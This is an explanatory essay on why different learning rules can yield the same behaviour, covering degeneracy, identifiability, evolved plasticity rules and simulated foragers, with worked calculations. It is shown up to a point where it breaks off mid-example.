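# Different Learning Rules, Same Behaviour: Degeneracy in Trained Systems and the Limits of Interpretation

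## Learning rules, degeneracy and identifiability

A learning rule is the formula or procedure by which a system changes its weights or internal state in response to experience. Researchers who study learning in animals, simulated organisms and AI systems often want to know which rule a particular system follows. They may not be able to tell from its behaviour, because different rules can produce the same behaviour. For example, in *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms*, Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina (2023) evolved simulated foragers that used quite different rules to find good food.

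Biologists call this situation degeneracy. Statisticians use a related term, identifiability, for what one can establish from a given body of data. People easily confuse the two, but much of the argument about learning rules depends on distinguishing them.

### Weights and the rules that change them

An artificial neural network consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a weight, which multiplies the number passing through it. A unit with inputs x₁ and x₂ and weights w₁ and w₂ computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and usually applies another function to the sum. In a brain, the corresponding connections are synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. The strength of a synapse sets how much the first (presynaptic) cell affects the second (postsynaptic) one, and much of learning consists of changes to these strengths. A learning rule that acts on synapses, real or simulated,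 is called a plasticity rule.

The best-known family of plasticity rules goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection strengthens when the cells at both ends are active together. Frémaux and Gerstner (2016), in *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, write the general Hebbian rule as a rate of change H(pre, post), where H can be any function of presynaptic and postsynaptic activity. The simplest case is

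Δw = η · x · y

where x is the input, y the output and η the learning rate, a number that sets the size of each step. Nothing in this formula registers whether the change did the system any good.

That is a serious limitation for an animal in a T-shaped maze, an example from Frémaux and Gerstner. When the animal turns left at the junction, cells that represent the junction and cells that represent the left turn are active together, so a Hebbian rule strengthens the link between them whether or not there is food on the left. A reward-modulated rule adds a third factor, a signal of success that reaches many synapses at once. The neurotransmitter dopamine is usually proposed as the carrier of this signal, which is often the reward minus the reward the animal expected. In the simplest version, the signal multiplies the Hebbian term, so a signal of zero blocks the change and a negative one turns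 strengthening into weakening. *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (2026) notes that biologists have evidence for both effects of dopamine.

One more rule recurs throughout the subject. The delta rule changes each weight in proportion to its input times the prediction error:

Δw = η · x · (R − y)

Here y is the system's prediction and R is the value that arrives. With a single weight of 0.3 and an input of 2, the prediction is 0.6. If R is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the error is 0.4 and the weight rises by 0.08, so the next prediction for the same input is 0.76. The steps shrink with the error and stop when the prediction is right. Multiplying out the bracket gives ηxR − ηxy, a term that depends on the reward and a Hebbian term with its sign reversed.

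### Two levels of search

In nature, evolution supplies the learning rule. Midler and Vazquez (2026) describe brains as the product of two kinds of optimisation, natural selection over generations and learning within a lifetime. Researchers can copy this arrangement in a computer with an outer search, which may be simulated evolution or some form of training. The search tries out many learning rules, each of which governs how a single system learns during its lifetime, and selects rules only by how well the systems perform after learning.

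Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, ran an early experiment of this kind. His networks had one layer of weights and a single output unit, and had to learn to classify patterns from examples with known answers. The genome held only the coefficients of a formula for changing a weight, built from four quantities available at the connection: the input a, the output o, the correct answer t and the present weight w. The formula had ten possible terms, which were these four quantities and the six products of two different ones.

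Chalmers scored each rule by using it to train networks with random starting weights, going through the examples about ten times, and measuring the remaining error. He averaged the scores over some 20 tasks, where 50% meant chance and 100% meant perfect learning. A population of 40 genomes then reproduced, recombined and mutated for 1,000 generations. Chalmers ran the whole process ten times, and eight of the runs ended with the following rules.

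| Rule for Δw, simplified | Score | Does the weight stop changing once the output is correct? |
|---|---|---|
| a(t − o) | 89.6% | Yes |
| 4a(t − o) | 98.0% | Yes |
| 8(a − 0.5)(t − o) | 98.3% | Yes |
| 4(a − 0.25)(t − o) | 97.6% | Yes |
| ¼(4t + 4at − a − 2o − 2ao − 2ot), found in three runs | 92.9%, 93.2%, 94.3% | Not in general |
| ¼(t − 2o + wo + wt − 2ao + 4at) | 89.8% | Not in general |

The top two rules in the table are the delta rule at different learning rates, and the next two are close relatives. The last two work on a different principle, since they keep changing the weights when there is no error left to correct. Yet the final rule scored 89.8% and the slower delta rule scored 89.6%. Scores for a single rule varied by more than a point between runs, because each run drew its own tasks and starting weights, so the 0.2-point gap is not meaningful. Someone who had only the scores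 could not tell which of these two rules had produced which score.

### Degeneracy and redundancy

Degeneracy occurs when structurally different mechanisms produce the same outcome. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally popularised the term in biology with *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001). The classic example is the genetic code, in which several different three-letter DNA sequences can specify the same amino acid.

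Redundancy, unlike degeneracy, is the presence of several copies of the same part. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, an article on the immune system, explains the difference with boats. A boat with twin engines is redundant, while a boat with sails and oars is degenerate. Bad fuel will stop both engines, but a calm disables the sails and not the oars. The example also shows that degeneracy is relative to an outcome and to a range of conditions. Sails and oars both move the boat on a breezy day, but a test in still air would distinguish them.

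Degeneracy can occur within one system, such as a boat with both sails and oars. The term also covers separate systems that each have only one way of doing the same job, as when two neighbouring foragers use different learning rules.

The best-known quantitative demonstration comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of nerve cells in the stomach of crustaceans. It produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely the circuit's components must be set to produce this rhythm. They built a model with three cells, one for each group, and seven synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker cell, five of the second cell and six of the third, with different internal properties. Four of the synapses could take five strengths and the other three could take six, ranging from zero to a strength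 that almost completely determines the receiving cell's voltage. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

About a fifth of the circuits, 4,047,375, fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a much stricter test, based on recordings from 99 lobsters. They measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, and accepted only model circuits that fell within two standard deviations of the animals' average on all 15. Of the total, 452,516 circuits (2.2%) passed. These still included all 150 possible combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses still ranged over every strength tested. In one pair of circuits with nearly identical rhythms, all the conductances the team compared (measures of how readily current flows through a membrane or synapse) differed at least threefold.

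The circuits could not vary freely in every respect. The synapse from the second cell to the third exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, though the scale ran to 100, and this synapse is weak in real animals too. The choice of pacemaker cell largely fixed the speed of the rhythm. Some parts of a degenerate system can therefore vary widely while others hardly vary, and it takes a search like this one to find out which.

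A database of simulations can show that different circuits could produce similar rhythms, but only measurements on living tissue can show whether this happens in lobsters and crabs. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, a reply to the study, Nowotny and Rabinovich doubted that databases of models were adequate to answer that question. Prinz and colleagues could already cite evidence that conductances in the same identifiable cell differed severalfold between animals, and a 2023 commentary, *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, reports that recordings have since confirmed similar rhythms in animals whose circuits differ.

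### Identifiability

A mechanism is identifiable from a given kind of data if, under stated assumptions, it is the only one that fits. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) define this formally for statistical models. Two sets of parameter values are observationally equivalent if they assign the same probabilities to practically every possible observation, and a model is identifiable if no two different sets of its parameter values are observationally equivalent. Mechanisms that are indistinguishable with a given kind of data form an equivalence class.

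In a simple example, a signal x passes through two connections in a row, with weights a and b, and an observer sees only x and the output y = a·b·x. Weights of 2 and 3 give y = 6x, as do 1 and 6, or −2 and −3. The equivalence class contains every pair whose product is 6, so the observer can identify the product but neither of the weights.

More observations of x and y would not narrow the class, however many were collected. This is called structural non-identifiability. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (Alsammani, 2026) treats it as a property of the model's equations together with the choice of what to measure. The test for structural identifiability assumes perfect, noise-free data. If several sets of parameter values fit even such data, choosing between them requires measuring something else or bringing in outside knowledge. In the example,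 one measurement of the signal between the two connections would reveal both weights. Knowing beforehand that b is 3 would also reveal them, but the result would depend on that assumption being correct.

Sometimes only a finite number of values fit the observations. If the output were a²·x and the observer found it to be 9x, a would have to be 3 or −3. Alsammani calls a quantity like this locally but not globally identifiable.

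Practical non-identifiability, by contrast, arises when the data are too few or too noisy, so more or cleaner data would resolve it. Suppose b is known to be 1 and a is either 1.0 or 1.1. Each measurement, taken at x = 1, has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single measurement therefore barely helps to distinguish the two values, but the average of 2,500 measurements has a standard error of 0.02, which puts the values five standard errors apart.

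Confusing the two leads to claims that are too strong. In *Indistinguishable network dynamics can emerge from unalike plasticity rules*, Ramesh and colleagues inferred plasticity rules from simulated neural activity and found several that fitted. In the reviews published by *eLife*, the second reviewer objected that they had failed to distinguish the rules but had concluded that nobody could, even in principle. The rule that generated the data was a polynomial, and two different polynomials cannot agree everywhere, so the reviewer thought that rich enough data could separate them. The reviewer suspected that the size of the dataset, the very flexible form of the candidate rules and the fitting method had all contributed to the failure. The reviewer also suspected that the method had matched only the neuron's output and ignored its inputs. If so, part of the ambiguity would have been structural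 for that restricted kind of data.

### Variety among systems and uncertainty about one system

The statement that many mechanisms fit a behaviour can mean two things. Systems that behave the same way may have different internal mechanisms, or the evidence may be too limited for an observer to tell which mechanism a single system has.

The first reviewer's main objection to the interpretation of the plasticity study by Ramesh and colleagues was that it had no separate evidence that the variation in its models reflects real differences between animals. The work on crustaceans does have such evidence, the reviewer wrote. The plasticity study showed "uncertainty that the experimenter has about what is going on in a circuit" seen through one kind of measurement. That uncertainty is a reason to design more informative experiments, but it doesn't support the conclusion that brains use many different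 rules.

Trained networks can differ in mechanism even when there is little uncertainty about how each one works. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks of 100 units each to switch between four rhythms on command. The training score depended only on the frequencies in the averaged output, not on how the network produced them. They had every weight and the activity of every unit, so they could examine the mechanisms directly. Some switches activated a different group of units, some shifted the network's average level of activity, and others changed the timing between units so that their signals cancelled or reinforced one another. The mechanism a network used for a given pair of rhythms varied from one training run to the next.

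Uncertainty can also exist without variety. If a thousand copies of the two-connection circuit all had weights of 2 and 3, an observer who saw only inputs and outputs could not determine the weights of any copy, but would be wrong to infer from this that the copies differed.

The one real connection between degeneracy and identifiability is that if several mechanisms could produce an outcome, data on that outcome alone cannot single out one of them. Other data might, and knowing that several mechanisms are possible is not enough to tell how many are in use.

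The difference matters because better measurement reduces uncertainty but only shows variety more clearly. Variety also undermines the standard practice of averaging over animals, which, as Prinz and colleagues point out, assumes that differences between them are noise. Suppose half the circuits in a colony had weights of 2 and 3 and the other half had weights of −2 and −3. Every circuit would multiply its input by six, but both average weights would be zero, and a circuit with those weights would transmit nothing.

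## An experiment in which evolved foragers learn by different rules

In 2023 Giannakakis and colleagues evolved two kinds of simulated forager. Stationary agents judged food presented to them, while moving agents had to travel to food and choose what to eat. The stationary agents that had to predict a food's value all evolved nearly the same learning rule, the delta rule. The moving agents foraged well, but their rules had no discernible pattern. Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina (2024), in *Network bottlenecks and task structure control the evolution of interpretable learning rules*, then studied the moving agents more closely, using fixed ingredient values and an outer search with several stages.

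### Foods and the plastic network

Every food in the simulation is a mixture of N ingredients. Each ingredient has a hidden value, evenly spaced from −1 to 1 across the ingredients, so some are nourishing and others are poisonous. The amount of each ingredient in a food is a random number between 0 and 1. The food's value is the sum of each ingredient's amount multiplied by its value. For example, if three ingredients have values of −1, 0 and 1, a food with 0.2 of the first, 0.5 of the second and 0.9 of the third is worth −0.2 + 0 + 0.9 = 0.7.

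An agent senses the amounts but not the values. Its plastic network, the part that learns during life, has one input for each ingredient and a single output unit. In the basic version the output is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

where x₁ is the amount of the first ingredient and w₁ is the weight on that input. Each weight therefore acts as an estimate of one ingredient's value, and y is an estimate of the value of the whole food. The agent then receives the food's true value, R, as feedback, and the learning rule adjusts the weights.

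### The eight-coefficient rule

The researchers did not choose a learning rule in advance. They wrote down a general formula and left the outer search to set its coefficients. For the weight on ingredient i, the formula is

Δwᵢ = η [ R(θ₁xᵢy + θ₂y + θ₃xᵢ + θ₄) + θ₅xᵢy + θ₆y + θ₇xᵢ + θ₈ ]

Here η is the learning rate, and θ₁ to θ₈ are coefficients shared by every connection. Each of the formula's four basic terms appears once multiplied by the reward and once without it.

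| Term | Coefficient when multiplied by the reward | Coefficient without the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input times output, xᵢy | θ₁ | θ₅ |
| Output, y | θ₂ | θ₆ |
| Input, xᵢ | θ₃ | θ₇ |
| Constant | θ₄ | θ₈ |

Many familiar rules are special cases. If θ₅ is 1 and the others are 0, the formula becomes the simple Hebbian rule. If θ₃ is 1, θ₅ is −1 and the others are 0, it becomes ηxᵢR − ηxᵢy, which is the delta rule.

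Doubling all eight coefficients and halving η leaves the rule unchanged. To make rules comparable, the researchers divided each evolved set of coefficients by its largest absolute value and multiplied η by the same number. Every reported rule therefore has coefficients between −1 and 1, with at least one equal to 1 or −1.

Hebbian terms can make weights grow without limit, so the program also normalises them after each update. In most of the experiments it does this by subtracting the average weight from every weight. Suppose an agent uses the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1, starts with weights of zero, and receives the food worth 0.7 in the example above. Its prediction is 0, so the error is 0.7 and the rule adds 0.014, 0.035 and 0.063 to the three weights. Subtracting their average leaves about −0.023, −0.002 and 0.026. After one food, the weights are still far too small, but they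 are in the right order. The true values also average zero, so the subtraction can never move the weights further from them.

Subtracting the average also cancels the terms with θ₂, θ₄, θ₆ and θ₈, because they do not contain xᵢ and so add the same amount to every weight. According to the published formulas, these four coefficients could therefore take any value without changing what the agent learns.

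### Stationary agents and the delta rule

In the 2023 experiment with stationary agents, the program presented one food after another and gave feedback on each. The researchers added random noise to the feedback. During an agent's life, the ingredient values switched at random between two sets, which could be anything from identical to exactly reversed. Each agent began with weights midway between the two sets. Its score depended on its squared prediction errors over its lifetime.

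The outer search was a genetic algorithm, a simple simulation of evolution. It started with random learning rates and coefficients, let each agent learn, and ranked the agents by score. The best 10% went into the next generation unchanged, and copies of them with small random changes made up the other 90%.

Giannakakis and colleagues repeated this search for 100 combinations of noise and distance between the two sets of values. In all of them, θ₃ came out close to 1, θ₅ close to −1 and the other six close to 0, which gives the delta rule. This is a sensible solution because the value of a food is a weighted sum of its ingredients, and linear regression estimates the weights in such a sum. In *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) describe the delta rule, also known as the least mean squares (LMS) rule, as basically a way to do linear regression step by step.

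A short calculation shows why the rule settles on the true values. Let vᵢ be the true value of ingredient i, and let dᵢ = vᵢ − wᵢ be the gap between that value and the agent's weight. Without noise, the prediction error on a food is

e = R − y = d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + … + d_N x_N

The delta rule adds ηexᵢ to weight i, so the gap shrinks from dᵢ to dᵢ − ηexᵢ if e and dᵢ have the same sign, and some individual gaps may grow. What matters is the total squared gap, D = d₁² + … + d_N². Squaring the new gaps and adding them up gives

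change in D = −2ηe² + η²e²S = −ηe²(2 − ηS)

where S = x₁² + … + x_N². No amount exceeds 1, so S is at most N. If η is below 2/N, the bracket is positive, and D falls every time the agent makes an error. It stops falling only when the agent predicts every food correctly. Because the amounts of the ingredients vary independently, that requires every gap to be zero.

The same formula shows that if η is at most 1/N, each food removes on average at least η/12 of the remaining squared gap (1/12 is the variance of a random number between 0 and 1). With ten ingredients and a learning rate of 0.1, at most about 43% of the original squared gap would remain on average after 100 foods, and 1.5% after 500. An agent that eats only a few dozen foods could still be far from the truth, even if its learning rule would eventually reach it.

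Noise prevents the weights from settling completely. Even when they equal the true values, each noisy reward moves them slightly away, and a larger learning rate moves them further. Noise is one example of a wider limitation. According to *LMS learning algorithms*, an analysis of the rule's convergence, the delta rule does not generally converge when it cycles through a fixed set of examples and updates the weights after each one. The noise-free foraging task avoids this problem because a single set of weights fits every food exactly.

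The outer search adapted the learning rate to these conditions but did not change the form of the rule. Learning rates were higher when the two sets of values were further apart and lower when feedback was noisier. In some environments with high noise and similar sets of values, the learning rate fell to about zero, so the agents kept their initial weights for life. As switching became more frequent, the learning rate rose and then fell, because an agent cannot keep up with values that change too often.

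The form of the rule did change when the researchers altered the task. In a second version, the agent output 1 (eat) or 0 (leave) instead of an estimate, and its score was the total value of the food it ate. The rules that evolved had the form Δwᵢ = ηxᵢ(αR + β), where α and β depended on the output. These rules compare the reward with a threshold instead of the prediction used by the delta rule.

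### Moving agents

The moving agents live on a square of 300 by 300 units whose opposite edges join, so an agent that leaves on one side returns on the other. In the 2024 version, the square usually contains 100 foods at a time. When an agent eats one, a food with the same value appears at a random place. Good food therefore never runs out, and the average value of the available food stays close to zero.

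The plastic network senses the nearest food and passes its output, y, to a motor network. The motor network also receives the distance and direction of the food, the agent's velocity and its energy. Its two layers, of 30 and 15 units, convert these inputs into two outputs that control the agent's acceleration and turning. The motor network's weights evolve together with the learning rule but stay fixed during an agent's life. Only the plastic network learns, and it receives feedback only when the agent eats.

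Each agent lives for 5,000 time steps and starts with an energy of 2. Eating changes its energy by the value of the food. An agent whose energy drops below zero can no longer move, so a few bad meals early in life can end its foraging. An agent's fitness is its energy at the end of its life.

Evolving a motor network and a learning rule together from random starting points is difficult because a newborn agent with a poor motor network rarely reaches any food, so it has almost nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore used a curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult stages. In the first stage, the agents began life with the correct weights. In the next five, the program added random noise to these weights, with a spread that rose from 1 to 5. Since the correct weights lie between −1 and 1, the starting weights in the last stage were mostly noise, and an agent had to learn quickly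 to avoid poison. Each population had 100 agents and spent 250 generations on each stage.

Giannakakis and colleagues evolved 20 populations in this way and examined the best agent from each. The coefficients of these agents' learning rules differed widely, with no visible pattern. As a benchmark, they evolved five populations of "Oracle" agents, which had no plastic network and received the true value of the nearest food. The best learning agents reached a fitness above 250, against 383 ± 37 for the Oracle agents. The learned weights had a correlation of 0.92 ± 0.09 with the true ingredient values.

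The researchers' conclusion that the learning agents did about as well as possible is too generous, because 250 is only about two thirds of 383. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, since an agent has to eat some poison to find out what is poisonous. The figure of 250 is also for the best agent in a population of 100, which will usually have had some luck with its surroundings. In fresh environments the 20 winning agents averaged 137. The agents clearly learned to forage, but the results do not establish that all 20 rules were equally good.

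The correlation also measures only whether the weights rise and fall with the true values, not whether they are the right size. Weights ten times too large would have the same correlation as correct ones, but an agent that used them to predict a food's value would be badly wrong.

In the 2023 experiment, the learned weights of the moving agents varied much more in size from agent to agent, and their correlation with the true values was weaker. In many agents the correlation was consistently negative, so the plastic network gave good food a low number and bad food a high one, but these agents foraged as well as the others.

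Two differences between the experiments could account for this. The 2024 curriculum started with correct weights, so the motor networks first evolved to use estimates with the right sign, and later stages may have preserved that arrangement. The 2023 agents whose rules and weights the researchers compared lived in worlds where the values could switch at any step with a probability of 0.001, or about five times in 5,000 steps. An agent might not have finished relearning after a recent switch. Neither explanation has direct support, because the researchers did not test how the curriculum or the switching alone affected the weights.

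Some of the variation among the rules may have had no effect. If mean subtraction cancels four of the coefficients, selection will not favour any particular values for them, and they can drift. But drift cannot explain all of the variation, because θ₃, the coefficient on the product of input and reward, also showed no pattern, and subtraction does not cancel it. Drift also does not explain why the four coefficients settled near zero in the stationary agents, since nothing in the published formulas would have pushed them there.

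### What the comparison isolates

The stationary and moving agents in the 2023 experiment had the same kind of plastic network, the same formula with eight coefficients and the same kind of genetic algorithm, so the formula itself cannot be the cause of the disorderly rules. Differences between environments are also an unlikely cause, since the stationary agents evolved the delta rule in 100 of them. The 2024 runs strengthen this point, because all 20 used the same ingredient values and still ended with dissimilar rules.

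Giannakakis and colleagues attribute the variety to the motor network, which can evolve to interpret many different signals. But adding a motor network also changed the agents' task, their experience and the difficulty of the outer search, any of which could have affected the rules.

Moving agents only had to eat good food and avoid bad food, so they did not need to predict exact values. In 2024 the researchers tested the effect of this difference in task using stationary agents. Some had to predict the value of each food, while others used the same kind of numerical output but scored points for the food they chose to eat. The prediction task again produced the delta rule. The decision task produced a rule with a strongly negative θ₆, which was closer to the rule of moving agents evolved under similar conditions. Changing the task was therefore enough to change the rule, even without a motor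 network.

These tests do not show whether the change of task could also produce a wide variety of rules. They included a penalty that pushed unnecessary coefficients towards zero, which would have hidden much of any variety. They also normalised the weights by keeping their total size constant instead of subtracting the average. The 2023 decision task had no such penalty and still led to a common form of rule, which suggests that the task alone does not explain the variety. However, its agents had only two possible outputs, so they are not an exact match for moving agents that pass on a number.

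Experience changed because a moving agent learns only from food it has reached and eaten. It may eat rarely, and its own behaviour determines which foods it learns about. The researchers examined part of this effect by testing stationary agents that decided whether to eat or leave each of 125 foods. When agents received feedback only on the foods they accepted, θ₁ and θ₃ took various values between 0 and 1 that added up to about 1. The output for an accepted food was always 1, so θ₁Rxᵢy + θ₃Rxᵢ equalled (θ₁ + θ₃)Rxᵢ, and only the sum of the two coefficients mattered. When agents received feedback on every food, θ₁ fell to about 0 and θ₃ rose to about 1, as in the corresponding moving agents. The researchers infer that moving agents often eat food by mistake after judging it bad, and so get feedback on both kinds of judgement.

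Finally, the outer search became much harder. For a stationary agent, it had to find nine numbers (the learning rate and eight coefficients). A motor network with five inputs, layers of 30 and 15 units, and two outputs adds 630 connection weights. A search of that size may stop at a rule that works reasonably well without finding a better one, and separate runs may stop at different rules.

Earlier work shows that this can happen without a motor network. Chalmers estimated that his search found the delta rule in only about 20% of runs, although it was one of his best rules when given a suitable learning rate. The worst of the ten runs he lists scored only 79.2%, so rules that differed in form often differed in how well they worked too.

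A more recent foraging experiment had a similar outcome. Yaman, Iacca and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Plasticity for Autonomous Learning under Changing Environmental Conditions*, evolved agents that had to collect items of one colour and avoid those of another, with the colours swapping roles every 5,000 steps. The learning rule was a table with eight entries, each of which set whether a connection strengthened, weakened or stayed the same in a given situation. This allowed 6,561 rules, not counting the learning rate. The researchers took the ten best rules from each of 30 runs and found only 15 distinct ones among the 300. The most common appeared 164 times and had a median fitness of 48.63. The others had medians between 8.82 and 44.23, so most runs that ended with a different rule had done worse.

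Yaman and colleagues also found that rules with similar scores can produce visibly different behaviour. In a second task, agents had to catch prey and escape from predators. The two best rules had median scores of 24.20 and 23.84, but agents with one rule moved straight ahead until they met something, while those with the other moved diagonally. The evidence that the foragers of Giannakakis and colleagues behaved alike is mainly their fitness, which could be similar even if they searched in different ways.

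A cleaner test of the motor network's role would keep one evolved motor network fixed and evolve many learning rules to work with it. The search would then involve only nine numbers, as it did for the stationary agents, but the task and the source of experience would be the same as for the other moving agents. If the rules still varied widely, neither the size of the search nor differences between motor networks could explain the variation.

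The system is also very simple. Its plastic part has one layer and one output, a food's value is an exact weighted sum of its ingredients, and the feedback after a meal is a precise number. An animal has many layers of connections that change at once, and it gets no such number after eating. Giannakakis and colleagues called their 2023 system a toy model and said the foraging simulations were limited by computing power and far from exhaustive. They suggested adding more plastic layers, feedback connections and plasticity in the motor network, any of which could change how much the rules vary.

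## Why different learning rules reach the same outcome

Learning rules with different equations can produce the same behaviour for several reasons. Some of their terms may cancel, and others may always act together, so that only their sum matters. Two rules may also reach the same weights by different paths, or reach different weights that work equally well for the task.

The plastic network in the foraging experiments is simple enough that each case can be worked through by hand. The examples reuse the food worth 0.7, which contains amounts of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 of ingredients worth −1, 0 and 1 respectively. The learning rate is 0.1.

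### Terms that cancel

Four of the eight terms in the general formula contain xᵢ, the amount of the ingredient, and four do not. Sorting them into two groups gives

Δwᵢ = η(Axᵢ + B)

A = θ₁Ry + θ₃R + θ₅y + θ₇

B = θ₂Ry + θ₄R + θ₆y + θ₈

The reward R and the output y belong to the food as a whole, so A and B are the same for every ingredient. After each update, the program subtracts the average weight from every weight. The update has just raised that average by η(Ax̄ + B), where x̄ is the average amount of an ingredient in the food. If the weights averaged zero beforehand, each one ends up at

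wᵢ + ηA(xᵢ − x̄)

and B has disappeared, which makes θ₂, θ₄, θ₆ and θ₈ inert. Giannakakis and colleagues do not report this result, but it follows from their equations.

For example, two agents with weights of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 both predict 0.35 for the food. One uses the delta rule, and the other uses the same rule with all four inert coefficients set to 1.

| | Ingredient 1 | Ingredient 2 | Ingredient 3 |
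|---|---|---|---|
| Change under the delta rule | 0.0070 | 0.0175 | 0.0315 |
| Change with the four extra terms | 0.2365 | 0.2470 | 0.2610 |
| Change after subtraction, both agents | −0.0117 | −0.0012 | 0.0128 |

The researchers divided each rule by its largest coefficient, so variation in the inert coefficients can cause variation in the other four. Suppose two agents have the delta rule, one with θ₈ = 0 and the other with θ₈ = 4. They learn identically because θ₈ is inert, but after the division the first has a θ₃ of 1 and the second has a θ₃ of 0.25. If all eight coefficients were of similar size before the division, an inert one would be the largest in about half of the runs.

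The lack of pattern in θ₃ is therefore weaker evidence of real variety than it seems. However, Giannakakis and colleagues noted in their 2023 paper that θ₃ was positive in every run of a variant with a two-valued output, in contrast to the standard moving agents, which implies that some of the standard agents had a negative θ₃. If their learning rates were positive, dividing by them cannot have caused that difference, because dividing by a positive number does not change a coefficient's sign.

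So some of the scatter is real, but the published plots do not show how much. A better comparison would leave out the four inert coefficients and divide the rest by the largest among them.

The division might also explain why the inert coefficients came out near zero in the stationary agents. If θ₃ and θ₅ had grown to about 20 and −20 while the learning rate shrank to match, inert coefficients of about 1 would appear as 0.05. Alternatively, the stationary simulations may not have subtracted the average weight.

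Physicists use the term "gauge freedom" for a change of parameters that alters no prediction. *Gaugefixer* (Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney, 2026) deals with gauge freedoms in models that predict the activity of a DNA, RNA or protein sequence. In its smallest example, a sequence is a single letter, A or B, and the model predicts its activity by adding a constant to the letter's value. With a constant of 0 and values of 0 for A and 2 for B, the predicted activities are 0 and 2. A constant of 1 with values of −1 and 1 gives the same predictions, as do infinitely many other choices.

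No amount of data can distinguish between these choices. Martí-Gómez and colleagues therefore impose a constraint, such as requiring the letter values to add up to zero, before they interpret parameters or compare models. *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* adds that these differences have no biological meaning even in principle. For the foragers, the simplest constraint would be to set the four inert coefficients to zero.

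These coefficients have no effect only because the agents normalise their weights by subtraction. Giannakakis and colleagues also evolved agents that normalise by multiplying all the weights by a common factor, so that their absolute values add up to 3. If the two agents in the table had used this method, the coefficients would have made their weights differ. The first agent would have weights of about −1.42, 0.05 and 1.53, and the second about −0.62, 0.58 and 1.80.

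Giannakakis and colleagues found that, with this normalisation, agents with a numerical output evolved a negative θ₆. The equations suggest that it evolved because it pulls the average weight towards zero, as the subtraction did. The average amount of an ingredient is 0.5, so the average output is half the sum of the weights. A negative θ₆ therefore lowers every weight when that sum is positive and raises every weight when it is negative.

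### Terms that always act together

Sometimes two terms differ in general but are identical in every situation an agent encounters. For example, the stationary agents that got feedback only on the food they ate had an output of 1 at every update, so only the sum of θ₁ and θ₃ mattered.

For the same reason, θ₅ merges with θ₇, θ₂ with θ₄, and θ₆ with θ₈. The outer search adjusts eight coefficients, but the agents' experience depends on only four sums.

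An update after a rejected food distinguishes the members of each pair, because the two terms add up to (θ₃ + θ₁)Rxᵢ when the output is 1 (accepted) but to (θ₃ − θ₁)Rxᵢ when it is −1 (rejected). The table shows the effect for the food worth 0.7.

| θ₁ | θ₃ | Change after eating (y = 1) | Change after leaving (y = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.014, 0.035, 0.063 | 0.014, 0.035, 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.014, 0.035, 0.063 | 0, 0, 0 |
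| 1 | 0 | 0.014, 0.035, 0.063 | −0.014, −0.035, −0.063 |

When an agent wrongly rejects a good food, it learns nothing under the rule in the second row, and its weights move the wrong way under the rule in the third. These flaws matter only if the agent gets feedback on rejected foods, which explains why the rule settled on θ₃ alone when the agents got feedback on every food.

The agents that updated only after eating performed well despite the undetermined coefficients. After 15 generations of evolution, the average agent could recognise poisonous food with more than 99% accuracy by the end of its life.

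It is unclear whether θ₁ and θ₃ took intermediate values in individual runs. Giannakakis and colleagues write that the two coefficients were "on average" between 0 and 1 and added up to about 1. If they divided these rules by the largest coefficient too, and the other coefficients were close to zero, then either θ₁ or θ₃ must have been 1 in each run and the other close to 0. The intermediate averages would then come from mixing runs of both kinds. If they did not divide, individual runs could have had intermediate values. In either case, the data determine only the sum of θ₁ and θ₃.

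Researchers face the same problem when they infer a plasticity rule from recordings. In *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules*, Mehta, Tyulmankov and colleagues (2024) note that x and x² are indistinguishable if x is always 0 or 1. A rule that depends on the input x and one that depends on x² would then produce the same changes. An input of 0.5 would distinguish them, since its square is 0.25.

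Mehta and colleagues expect that infinite data would make the rules they fit unique. That can only be true if the data also become more varied. For example, x and x² are equal at 0 and 1, so a million more inputs of 0 and 1 would not help tell them apart.

They also describe how the output can hide differences between weights. Their model neuron has a sigmoid output, which flattens out as it approaches 1. If a rule can only strengthen connections, the neuron eventually reaches the flat part. A total input of 6 gives an output of 0.9975, and a total input of 12 gives 0.99999. The weights could double while the output hardly changed, so a fitted rule could reproduce the neuron's activity well even if it got the weights badly wrong. Weaker inputs would bring the neuron back to the steep part of the curve and reveal the difference.

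### Different routes to the same weights

Other rules make visibly different changes at each step but stop at the same place. The delta rule moves the weights by ηex, where e is the prediction error and x stands for the list of ingredient amounts. A whole family of rules comes from multiplying this change by a matrix P:

Δw = ηePx

Multiplying a step in the weights by a matrix P can change the step's length and direction. If P is symmetric and positive-definite, meaning that x·Px is above zero for every list of numbers x that isn't all zeros, any change in direction is less than a right angle. A simple example is a P that multiplies the change in each weight by a separate positive number, which gives each weight its own learning rate.

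The change is zero whenever the error is zero, whatever P is. If the agent predicts every food correctly, it stops learning under any rule in the family. To show that the weights also get there, let d be the list of gaps between the true values and the weights, as in the proof for the delta rule. Instead of the total squared gap, use the quantity D = d·P⁻¹d, where P⁻¹ is the matrix that undoes P. D is zero only if every gap is zero. One update changes it by

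−ηe²(2 − η x·Px)

This is the earlier formula with x·Px in place of S. If the learning rate is small enough to keep the bracket positive for every food, D falls with each error. All these rules therefore reach the true values when foods are varied and the feedback is exact.

Suppose one agent uses the delta rule and another learns four times as fast about the third ingredient. Both start with weights of zero and do not subtract the average. After the food worth 0.7, their weights are

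- 0.014, 0.035 and 0.063 with the delta rule, which now predicts 0.077 for the same food
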